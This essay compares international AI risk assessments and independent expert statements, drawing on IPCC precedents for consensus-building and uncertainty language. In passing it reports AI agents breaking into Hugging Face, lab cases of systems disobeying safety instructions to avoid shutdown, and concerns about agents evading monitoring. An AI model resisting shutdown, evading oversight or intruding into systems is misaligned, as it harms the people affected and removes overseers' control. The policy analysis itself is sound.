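The scholarly case against a single official synthesis is older than the debate about AI. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 Nature commentary, Andy Stirling of the University of Sussex compared 63 peer-reviewed studies of the health and environmental risks of energy technologies. Most gave fairly narrow ranges, but they disagreed so widely that together they offered policymakers no clear answer. Much of the spread came from choices researchers made before they measured anything, such as which harms to count. An official synthesis has to rest on one set of those choices, and readers may never learn how other choices would change the result. Stirling wanted "plural and conditional" advice, in which experts state which conclusion follows from which assumptions.

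AI researchers have to make even more of these choices because their field has not settled its basic terms. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" about artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. Researchers who use the term appear to share a goal but may have quite different ones in mind. The paper is about choosing research goals and recommends pursuing several at once, but the same illusion could easily arise in an assessment.

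Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, think the disagreement is about more than vocabulary. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and contrasted this worldview with the belief that superintelligence is close. They say people in the two camps interpret the same evidence differently. If they are right, both camps can accept a reported test score, but any statement about what the score means for society will either be vague or favor one camp. Two reports, each written from a declared worldview, would at least let a minister see where they differ.

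As a small example, the two official bodies defined loss of control differently, and whether the Hugging Face break-in counted as loss of control depended on the definition used. A minister who had read only one definition would have had no reason to suspect this.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* makes a more political argument. The institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, claims that climate scientists feel pressure to conform, that the IPCC's process marginalises sceptics, and that governments can pack the author teams. The complaint about governments does not apply to the Safety Report, because its Chair appoints the writers. The complaint about conformity might apply, although the recruitment of Kapoor suggests that the Chair did not want a uniform team.

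The dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate shows a drawback of competing assessments. Campaigners cited the verdict of the cancer agency IARC, and manufacturers cited the European regulator's. Most people saw two official-looking answers and could pick the one they preferred.

For this reason, some people who favour several reports want to divide the work instead of duplicating it, as Pouget and colleagues proposed in a Carnegie Endowment paper (2024). United Nations University (2025) would instead widen each official body by bringing in social science, local knowledge and companies' insights, while guarding against conflicts of interest. Both proposals would fill gaps in coverage, but two teams working separately on the same question would catch errors more reliably.

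*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) instead proposes giving the job to one of the largest AI research conferences, using the IPCC's process as a guide. This would answer the American objection, since the UN would have no part in it, but it would not satisfy Stirling, because the aim would still be a single consensus. The paper acknowledges that critics have faulted the IPCC's focus on consensus.

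### How independent groups reach agreement

Stanford University's AI Index requires the least agreement of the main independent documents, because it consists mostly of figures. A Stanford team has published it since 2017, with a steering committee of researchers and people from industry. The team gathers data from many providers on test scores, investment, laws, public opinion and other subjects. The 2025 edition, which Nestor Maslej led, reported 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Readers can trace a number like that to its source and dispute it. This count deserves scrutiny because it comes largely from news coverage and would rise if journalists paid more attention to AI incidents.

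The Stanford team also ranks countries, and the ranking depends on how it weights the measures. At Davos in January 2026, the head of the International Monetary Fund put India in a second group of AI countries. Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, replied that Stanford ranked India third. The exchange shows that governments use unofficial sources and choose the ones that suit them.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Maharaj, Ong and colleagues, 2025) is a list of research problems that contributors could agree on without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. More than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese universities, met in Singapore in April 2025. A committee drafted the text and revised it after participants commented. The list's three parts cover assessing risks, building systems that are trustworthy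 from the start, and controlling them after release. The committee also looked for subjects on which rivals gain by cooperating, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information. Singapore's government convened the meeting, so the document is only partly independent of governments.

People who disagree about the size of a risk can often agree that it needs study, so this kind of consensus is fairly easy to reach, but it gives a minister less information. The main dispute is over emphasis. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay appeared the same month, would put more effort into making society resilient to AI's failures and less into controlling hypothetical superintelligent systems.

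The International Dialogues on AI Safety rely on private conversation. Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientists Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang have convened small groups of Chinese and Western scientists for a few days at a time. The first meeting was in England in October 2023, and later ones were in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Participants signed a statement at the end of each meeting. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice, they called for agreements under which national authorities would register models and report incidents to one another.

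These statements are much more prescriptive than either official report. They are valuable because senior scientists in two rival countries signed the same text, which their governments have rarely done on AI safety. But the participants came by invitation, and people who think such dangers are remote had little reason to attend. In rejecting global governance, Kratsios also in effect rejected the Venice proposals.

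In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that lowering the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed at first, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about the causes and remedies could all sign. As a result, readers could not tell whether a signatory thought extinction likely or merely possible.

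Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, replied that superhuman AI did not exist yet and was nowhere near the top of the list of such risks. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan also objected, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They were more worried about people using AI to gather wealth and power, and thought that institutions able to deal with present harms would also be better prepared for future ones.

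In September 2026 Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others published a paper on an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up AI research and so lead to still more capable systems. *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that the paper has more than 20 authors. Some of the paper's extrapolations, which its authors call tentative, suggest that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. A co-written paper has room for reasoning and caveats that do not fit in a one-sentence statement. Pachocki and Clark can also see evidence inside their companies that outsiders lack, though both companies have a stake in how governments respond.

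The same month, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam looked at recent trends and was not persuaded. He concluded that AI's performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stayed flat. The two sides disagree partly about which measurements to trust, so a joint assessment co-written by Naam might be more useful than another list of signatures.

### How they compare with the official reports

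These documents are less independent of the official reports than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, and he had a part in every independent text except the AI Index. Hinton, Russell, Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and Maslej was one of its core writers. The overlap helps the groups build on one another's work, but it weakens the case that they check one another. If Bengio and his collaborators share a mistaken assumption, that assumption could appear in all of these documents and look independently confirmed.

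| | Credibility | Salience | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Full review of the evidence, with many outside reviewers | Answers questions that governments asked | Nominees from 29 countries, but not the United States |
| UN Panel | Broad range of experts; first report thin on some subjects | Covers benefits and harms for all countries | General Assembly appointed it over American objections |
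| AI Index | Traceable data, some of it patchy | Figures that ministers can quote | No government role |
| Singapore Consensus | Strong on technical research | More useful to research funders than to ministers | Wide mix of institutions; one government as host |
| International Dialogues | Eminent signatories, little published evidence | Specific proposals for governments | Chinese and Western scientists, by invitation |
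| Extinction statement | Eminent signatories, no evidence in the text | Easy to understand and repeat | Anyone prominent who agreed could sign |
| Intelligence explosion paper | Reasoned argument, with company insiders among the authors | Bears on decisions due within a few years | Authors chose one another |

The official reports do best on legitimacy. Their lead on credibility is smaller, and the AI Index may be easier to check than either official report. The independent groups can be more salient when a question is urgent, since they can publish whenever enough people agree and are free to recommend a policy.

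### Whether governments listen to self-selected experts

A government can easily object that the signatories of any such statement chose themselves. The organisers do not normally count the people who declined to sign, so a reader cannot tell whether 350 names represent most of a field or a small part of it. No ministry nominated the signatories or commented on a draft, so a minister can ignore them without embarrassing anyone in government. A minister who ignores a report that the government helped to commission may have to explain why.

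The extinction statement is a good test of this reply, because governments took it up. It was 22 words long and came from a non-profit organisation. Soon after it appeared, Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, said that his government was looking at it very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Sunak quoted it in his speech before the Bletchley Park summit that October, less than five months after it was published.

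The signatories' jobs probably mattered as much as their expertise. At a meeting six days before the statement came out, Sunak had discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so he was already paying attention. The statement also asked for nothing that would require a government to spend money or lose it votes. Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems, and for governments to impose one if companies refused. It eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures, including Bengio's and Russell's, but no government imposed a pause.

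Von der Leyen and Sunak both quoted the extinction statement in speeches, but neither treated it as an assessment. In the same speeches, von der Leyen called for a body like the IPCC to report on AI's risks and benefits, and Sunak proposed what became the Safety Report.

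## Whether seeking agreement weakens the text

People who disagreed about almost everything else could sign the 22-word extinction statement because it contained so little. An assessment has hundreds of sentences, and someone has to settle the content of each. Critics who say that seeking agreement weakens the text are describing two different processes. Governments may bargain over the wording and cut whatever hurts their interests. Experts working without governments may include only claims that none of their colleagues will dispute. Giving authors control of the text prevents the bargaining but not the experts' caution, so an AI body could avoid government bargaining, the IPCC's best-known problem, and still publish a timid report.

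### Government bargaining in Berlin, 2014

In April 2014 delegates from about 195 countries met in Berlin to approve the summary of the IPCC's volume on limiting climate change. They removed material comparing the emissions of countries grouped by income. The 1992 climate convention puts heavier duties on developed countries than on developing ones. Emissions had grown quickly in upper-middle-income countries such as China, so the new grouping might have been used to argue that those countries should also take on heavier duties. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014) reports that a co-chair and several leading authors revisited the deleted content in the journal *Science* that July.

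In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?*, the Harvard economist Stavins (2014) complained about another section of the same summary, on international cooperation, which he had helped to draft. The plenary reached it at about ten on a Friday night. When delegates would not work through the text, the co-chairs gave a small group two hours to review it. Several of the group's members, perhaps most, were their countries' negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were reviewing a scholarly assessment of their own work. They would accept only text that made no government uncomfortable, and almost 75% of the section was removed, including nearly all the examples. Sometimes one or two countries could get a sentence removed. The plenary approved the remainder at about three in the morning.

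Stavins blamed the procedure, not any country or set of countries. In a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, he added that governments had cut passages because they conflicted with national positions, without questioning their scientific validity.

The volume's three co-chairs answered him in the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014). They pointed out that the summary was still scientifically credible because the authors had also agreed to the final wording, and that it recorded what governments could agree on at the time. The cuts did not affect the chapters or the longer Technical Summary, which governments had accepted.

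The authors' consent is a weak defence, because by one in the morning their only alternative was probably no section at all. The better defence is that approval commits governments to the text that remains. Here that was about a quarter of a section, and it lacked the examples a reader would have needed to judge which kinds of agreement work.

Chris Field, who co-chaired another IPCC working group, said in the Associated Press' *UN climate report balances science and politics* (2014) that scientists can add findings to the summary or remove them, while governments can only remove them. He thought this helped to explain why IPCC findings always sound so measured, though he also called many of the governments' interventions "incredibly helpful" for clarity.

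The Berlin cuts removed evidence about who was producing the emissions and how well cooperation had worked, but they did not make climate change look less dangerous. If governments had to approve an AI summary, they might therefore be most likely to cut sentences about national companies, export controls or broken summit promises, while keeping general warnings about the technology.

### What governments can still influence

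Neither AI body gives governments the one-way valve that Field described. At the United Nations briefing on the *Preliminary Report* in July 2026, Bengio said that people who had seen the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary had advised the UN Panel to keep science and policy apart. Governments can still influence the text indirectly, through nominations, comments and money.

Governments disagreed about nominations when they negotiated the UN Panel's terms. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that the bloc of developing countries wanted more say in choosing experts and a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration. Richer countries opposed any such link. Governments could not agree on detailed rules, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the Panel to write its own. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for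 the establishment and functioning* (2025), Panel members elect their co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs and set up whatever working groups they need.

Governments therefore have little control over procedure. But the members' terms end in 2029, and a government that disliked the early reports could press for different members next time. This is slow, but it could change a report more thoroughly than any edit, because different people would write it.

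Government nominees see drafts of the Safety Report, and their comments are a more immediate influence on it. The Chair can refuse any request. However, the Safety Report's published documents don't record what nominees asked for, whereas readers can look up each government's written requests to the IPCC. There is no public evidence that nominees have weakened the text, but outsiders would struggle to find out if they had.

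Funders cannot easily use money to change a particular sentence, though a lack of money can stop a report altogether. The British government supplies much of the Safety Report's secretariat. The UN Panel has donors and depends on the UN, whose member states do not always pay their contributions in full and on time, as Guterres complained at the July briefing.

One compromise would let governments edit the text but make editing difficult. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) sets out the Oxford Martin plan, in which changing the experts' text would take 27 votes on a council of 40 states. It compares the right to add a dissenting footnote to the reservations that states attach to treaties. Under the 27-vote rule, one or two delegations could not have removed a sentence in Berlin. Governments could still have removed a passage that embarrassed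 most of them, and Stavins's account suggests that there were such passages.

### Experts who err on the side of least drama

In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists prize restraint, so they ask for more evidence before accepting an alarming conclusion than an unalarming one. A simple fear of being wrong would make them equally wary of predicting too much and too little. Brysse and colleagues reviewed earlier comparisons of IPCC projections with what happened and found that most of the errors were underestimates. For instance, the IPCC's 2001 report projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

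The main example is the sea-level range in the IPCC's 2007 report. In the preceding decade, researchers had observed parts of the West Antarctic ice sheet changing much faster than their models simulated. Rapid disintegration of the whole sheet could raise the sea by 3 to 6 metres over centuries or millennia. The IPCC could have used the models with a warning, given rough estimates from simpler methods, or called its figure a probable lower bound. Instead, it added up the contributions it could calculate reasonably well, from the expansion of warming water and the melting of glaciers and ice-sheet surfaces. It also made a small adjustment that assumed ice would keep flowing into the sea at about the recent rate.

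The resulting projection was a sea-level rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. The report included a caveat about the missing ice loss, but a planner who copied only the numbers could easily have taken 0.59 metres for the worst case. Some estimates published soon afterwards reached two metres. In 2021 the top of the IPCC's likely range across its scenarios was about one metre.

Several of the 2007 authors told Brysse and colleagues that they had made the best judgement possible with the information they had. The simpler methods were new and had not passed peer review. This is a reasonable defence of each step, but the authors had no good number for rapid ice loss, and without any government deleting text, they produced a range that in effect counted the acceleration as zero.

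The reaction to a NASA warning in 1992 shows why scientists might prefer this kind of error. That February, the agency said a large ozone hole could open over the Arctic in the spring, because its researchers had measured high levels of a chlorine compound that destroys ozone. The late winter was warmer than expected and no hole formed. The Washington Times accused NASA of crying wolf, and a NASA spokesman promised no further press release "until we have a complete story to tell". Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told Brysse and colleagues that scientists' best guesses for many recent climate scenarios had been worse than the ones the IPCC published. That would be direct evidence of self-censorship, but it rests on one person's account.

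The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, writing on the blog RealClimate, called the evidence for the thesis "weak tea". He argued that the sea-level case shows that scientists prefer numbers to qualitative judgement, not that they avoid drama, and that many researchers have made dramatic forecasts. Another scientist replied in the comments that such researchers are exceptions. He added that writing by consensus plausibly pulls a text towards the lowest common denominator, because scientists who stray from the moderate mainstream risk ridicule and public attack.

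Schmidt may well be right about the motive. But whether the ice was left out for fear of drama or distrust of rough estimates makes no difference to somebody building a sea wall. AI researchers have fewer trusted models than climate scientists do, so an AI panel that reported only what it could calculate would leave out even more.

### Broad consensus on the UN Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its report as a "broad consensus" and does not expect any member to endorse every point. (In its disclaimer, the panel calls the agreement "broad, but not unilateral", where "unilateral" presumably means "unanimous".) The panel does not say how many members must accept a finding, or what happens when several object.

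Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told reporters in July that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and "the minimum we all agree on". Forty scientists who have to agree move towards the centre rather than towards the most alarming claim, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. The National described this approach as deliberately cautious.

If Ressa meant "all" literally, her account conflicts with the disclaimer, and the difference is large. Suppose that each of the 40 members would accept a certain claim with probability 0.98, and that they decide independently. The chance that every one of them accepts it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times, or 45%. At 0.95 it is only 13%. A four-fifths rule, under which 32 votes are enough, gives very different results:

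| Chance that each member accepts the claim | Chance that all 40 accept | Chance that at least 32 accept |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 13% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.5% | 98% |
| 80% | 0.01% | 59% |
| 70% | Almost zero | 11% |

Requiring unanimity blocks most claims that nearly every member would accept. The four-fifths rule allows those claims but still blocks most claims that three in ten members would reject.

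Real members do not decide independently, because they read the same studies, listen to one another and defer to whoever knows the subject. An argument that persuades one member therefore tends to persuade others. Suppose that the 40 members form eight groups of five, that everybody in a group votes alike, and that each group has a 95% chance of accepting a claim. The chance of unanimity rises from 13% to 66%, because only eight independent votes are needed. The chance of passing the four-fifths rule falls to 94%, since two dissenting groups can block a claim. If all 40 voted alike, a claim would pass under either rule 95% of the time. The table therefore overstates how often a unanimity rule would block a claim when members deliberate together.

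Panels rarely drop a claim outright. When a member objects, they soften the wording until the member accepts it, for example by changing "will" to "may" or "experts" to "some experts". Requiring unanimity weakens reassuring claims as readily as alarming ones, so by itself it makes a text vague but not too optimistic. It makes the text understate risks only if members object more often to alarming claims, as Brysse and colleagues think scientists do.

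To avoid this problem, Morse and colleagues suggest that the annual report should by convention include every credible position on a disputed question. Their experts would still have to agree on the report, but they would only have to agree that a view was credible, which is much easier than agreeing that it was correct. The Safety Report instead gives its Chair the final say.

### What happened after the AI reports came out

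If caution has weakened the AI reports, later events should show that they understated AI risks and capabilities more often than they overstated them. The table compares some dated statements in the Safety Report with later evidence.

| Edition | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Future progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid | Progress was rapid, but no outcome could have contradicted the statement |
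| January 2025 | AI can do low- and medium-complexity cyber work | Within about a year, a developer reported an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work |
| January 2025 | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control | Nothing contradicted this for the systems of the time |
| February 2026 | The length of task that AI completes 80% of the time doubles about every seven months | The UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at 4.2 months |
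| February 2026 | Most experts agree that AI cannot do mathematics that needs novel insight | By September, AI had solved every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath |
| February 2026 | Nobody has reported an AI system carrying out a whole attack alone | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| February 2026 | Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control but show early signs of them | The July break-in was more serious than the earlier signs, but OpenAI contained the agents |

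AI capabilities advanced faster than the statements implied. The 50% time horizon was just over two hours in the October 2025 update. Had it doubled every seven months, it would have reached roughly four to six hours by May 2026, depending on the starting date. METR's estimate that month was at least 16 hours. That estimate was for a single model and at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, but the gap is too large for these limitations to explain fully.

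Any accurate description of a fast-improving technology will soon understate it, so falling behind is not yet evidence of timidity. Bengio's late note about o3 shows this kind of lag. To prove excessive caution, a critic would have to find a statement that was already too weak when the writers finished it. The seven-month doubling time is the best candidate, because it describes a rate, and a steady rate does not go out of date. By July the UN Panel was giving a range of four to seven months for certain software tasks, which included the faster estimate.

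The record on loss of control is harder to interpret. On 1 July the Panel wrote that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions and that evidence of violations was accumulating. Its example of systems disobeying safety instructions to avoid shutdown came from laboratories. The break-in at Hugging Face began ten days later. It fitted the Panel's general warning, but that warning would not have led a reader to expect anything like it so soon. The Safety Report's central judgement still stands, partly because the report defines loss of control strictly. Only a near-catastrophe could refute that judgement, so it will look correct for a long time, whether or not it was too cautious.

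### The charge that the reports overstate the risks

Other critics think the reports err in the opposite direction. They say that official bodies dwell on what Kratsios called "speculative risks", and that a careful tone makes the speculation look like science. The Panel's executive summary warns that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without giving a probability or date, so no outcome could prove the sentence wrong. Lowest-common-denominator drafting may encourage such sentences, because a member who thinks a catastrophe very unlikely can still accept the word "may".

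A report's choice of subjects can also exaggerate danger, even when every sentence is accurate. A minister who reads only the 2026 Safety Report, with its narrowed scope, will learn a good deal about AI-assisted biological weapons and little about bias in welfare software, although the evidence for such bias is stronger. The UN Panel says that AI is progressively lowering the expertise required for biological and chemical misuse, and that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. Critics could fairly ask for that uncertainty to get as much attention as the falling need for expertise.

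The errors about the DARPA contest and the automated laboratories also support these critics, since both made AI look more powerful than it is. The public presentation is more dramatic than the reports. Ressa told reporters that the minimum members agreed on was "alarming enough". Bengio described how AI might come to design its own successors and said some people in companies think this could happen in 18 months to two years, though he himself was agnostic.

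Social effects have also been slow to appear, which helps the case of Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow economic change. Two years after the interim edition raised the possibility of large job losses, researchers had found no effect on total employment, though some young workers had fared worse.

These critics can also cite precedents from climate science. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, projected more warming and more sea-level rise than occurred. Schmidt criticised researchers who had predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice by extending an exponential curve with no physical theory behind it. Projections of AI's time horizon also extend a curve with little theory behind it. So far AI has improved faster than the curve predicted, but that could change if developers reach an unforeseen limit.

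The two groups of critics mostly address different claims. The evidence so far supports the claim that the reports lag behind AI's capabilities, but gives much less support to the claim that they understate the harm those capabilities will do. On employment, a less worried reader would have predicted well. The main evidence that the reports do understate harm is the Hugging Face incident, in which a dangerous capability led to a real intrusion within months.

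### A record of forecasts

The climate-policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. compared IPCC projections with what happened, in work that Brysse and colleagues discuss. He concluded that published projections "should not be forgotten but should be rigorously compared with evolving observations". Neither AI body has made this easy, because both mostly describe the present or say that something could happen.

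Each edition could include about 40 forecasts that can be checked within a year or two. They should cover effects as well as capabilities, or they would test only one side's complaint. Suitable quantities to forecast would include the time horizon that METR reports for the best model on a given date, the employment rate of young programmers, and the number of confirmed intrusions that AI agents carry out without human direction. For each, the writers would give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result, and name the source that would be used to check it.

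If the ranges were sound, about four of the 40 results would land above them and four below. If the questions were also independent, 12 or more results would land above the ranges by chance less than once in a thousand times. On questions where higher means more capable or more harmful, that many results above would be strong evidence that the reports are too cautious, while that many below would be strong evidence that they exaggerate. But the questions would not be fully independent, since one unexpected breakthrough could raise many results together, so a fair test would need several editions and a wide mix of subjects.

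Such a score would show whether the text was biased but not whether the search for agreement had caused the bias. Testing that would require each expert to write down private forecasts before the group met. If the published ranges were milder than the typical private forecast and proved less accurate, discussion had weakened the report. It had improved the report if the published ranges proved more accurate. Publishing the drafts from before and after government comment would allow a similar test of the governments' effect on the text.

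Forecasts of this kind cannot settle the argument about the worst outcomes. An event with a 1% chance each year will probably not happen in the next decade, and if it doesn't, the results won't show whether a panel that gave that figure was more accurate than one that called the event impossible. Forecasts of warning signs, such as how often AI agents evade monitoring in normal use, would give some evidence sooner if the experts had agreed beforehand on what those signs would mean.

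## How to report uncertainty and expert disagreement

Only a small part of an assessment would consist of forecasts that can be checked against later events. Most of its findings describe existing evidence, and the writers have to tell readers how far to trust each one. The IPCC does this with calibrated language, in which every term has a fixed meaning, while the two AI bodies use ordinary prose.

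### Confidence and likelihood at the IPCC

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scheme for rating evidence and agreement. Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. They then rate agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of good research support the same conclusion.

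The authors use these two judgements to set a level of confidence, from very low to very high. More evidence or more agreement should raise confidence, but there is no formula, so two teams could reasonably reach different levels from the same combination. Confidence isn't a probability, so "high confidence" does not mean 80%. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report the evidence and agreement without assigning a confidence level.

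Likelihood terms do stand for probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". When authors give the likelihood of an event, they should have high or very high confidence in the analysis behind it, and they should give numbers if they can. They must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

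This scheme would suit AI in one respect, because it separates a shortage of evidence from a dispute about what the evidence means. There is limited evidence and low agreement on whether future systems will escape human control. The economic implications of high test scores are closer to a case of robust evidence with low agreement, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept many of the same scores as the people they argue with. The guidance also requires a "traceable account", a passage in the chapter explaining how the authors reached their judgement.

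Authors have found the IPCC's uncertainty scheme hard to apply. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that the IPCC has not updated it since 2010, although critics said that the Fifth Assessment used it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear.

### How readers interpret the terms

David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues tested whether the public understands the IPCC's likelihood terms. One sentence in the study said that heatwaves and heavy rain were "very likely" to become more frequent. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but most participants took it to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, and only a small minority gave an answer that matched the definition.

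The 2014 study covered 24 countries and 17 languages. People generally took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a research review, adds that answers were closer to the IPCC's meanings in countries that expressed more concern about climate change. Carnegie Mellon University describes the study as covering both policymakers and the public, but the misreadings it reports are the public's. Officials who regularly read assessments may do better.

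The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving readers a table to convert probability terms into numbers made them only slightly more accurate, and that some readers put the terms in the wrong order. Putting the numbers beside the words worked much better. For the most extreme terms, it doubled the share of answers that matched the IPCC's meaning, but that share had been small, so many readers probably still misread them.

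In a paper for an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication in Oslo, Budescu suggested going further by giving each term a default range, which authors could narrow when the evidence allowed. For example, "likely" might mean 60–85% by default, but authors could write "likely (65–75%)" in a particular sentence.

Two other findings matter more for AI than for most climate science. Readers take the same term to mean a higher probability when the outcome is severe, according to research cited in *Communicating the uncertainty in estimated greenhouse gas emissions from agriculture*. They also overestimate low probabilities in general, so if a report calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", readers will probably think it is much more likely than the writer meant.

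The phrasing of uncertainty also directs readers' attention. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that "it is possible" makes people think about an event happening, while "it is doubtful" makes them think about it not happening, even though a speaker could use either for the same odds. On biological weapons, the Safety Report used "no strong evidence" in 2024 and "could not rule out" in 2026. Both phrases fit an unproven risk, so readers can't tell how much of the change from a reassuring tone to an alarming one came from better models.

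Organisations still express probabilities in words partly because numbers can look more exact than the evidence behind them. *Verbal probabilities*, a 2019 study, says that some organisations want to avoid an "illusion of rigor". Words also help authors who disagree to settle on a sentence, because each can interpret it differently, but readers can also interpret it differently.

### Ordinary prose in the AI reports

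The interim Safety Report (Bengio et al.) was open about disagreement among its writers, stating, "We continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major." On future progress, it said that "some experts think a slowdown of progress is by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely. A minister could not tell from this whether the experts were evenly split or two people disagreed with everyone else.

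The interim edition was more helpful on why experts disagree. It explained that they often differ about the risks because they have different expectations about what steps society will take, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI will advance. But its page of "Differing views" was at the back, where someone who read only the summary would not see it.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was "plausible" that progress by 2030 would slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. The word does not indicate how likely each outcome is. In the foreword, Bengio says the team used new work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, to offer more specific scenarios and forecasts. The series is therefore moving slowly towards numerical forecasts.

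The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is clearest about uncertainty in its list of evidence gaps, where it uses phrases such as "science cannot yet say with confidence". Elsewhere its wording is less consistent. One chapter refers to "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes. Fifteen pages later, the Panel writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others dispute this. A rule requiring the Panel to rate the evidence and expert agreement behind every finding would probably have exposed the contradiction before publication.

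### One trial, written three ways

A trial of novices in a biology laboratory shows how much depends on how results are reported. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests.

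The participants worked without a teacher for eight weeks in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Their core tasks were to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus. Together, these tasks resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Four people with AI models completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, but with only nine successes, its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

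Other results favoured the group with models. In that group, 69% grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more of them reached the step. After the trial, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks and allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5%.

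An IPCC author might be tempted to write that AI "likely" helped, since 85.5% falls within that range. But one model, fitted after the event to one trial, hardly justifies high confidence. A stricter author would leave out the likelihood term:

> Language models available in mid-2025 may have modestly increased novices' success at laboratory tasks (limited evidence, medium agreement).

Agreement is at best medium because Anthropic's own study, which the Safety Report cites, found a substantial benefit. The words in brackets accurately show how little researchers know, but the sentence leaves out what they do know about the size of the effect, including that a benefit above 2.6 times is improbable. It also leaves out that there was no benefit on the main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

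In the style of the Safety Report, the finding might read:

> In the largest trial so far, novices with AI models were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, although those with AI got further on some tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

This version is the easiest to follow and reports the main result. However, many readers would take "no more likely" to mean that AI made no difference, when the trial was too small to rule out that AI doubled the likelihood.

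A report organised around expert opinion could use a survey from before the trial:

Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of novices with AI models to finish, compared with 12% of those without. In fact, about 5% of those with models and 7% of those without finished. Some researchers conclude that written tests exaggerate AI's usefulness to novices. Others think that people with more practice using the models would have done better.

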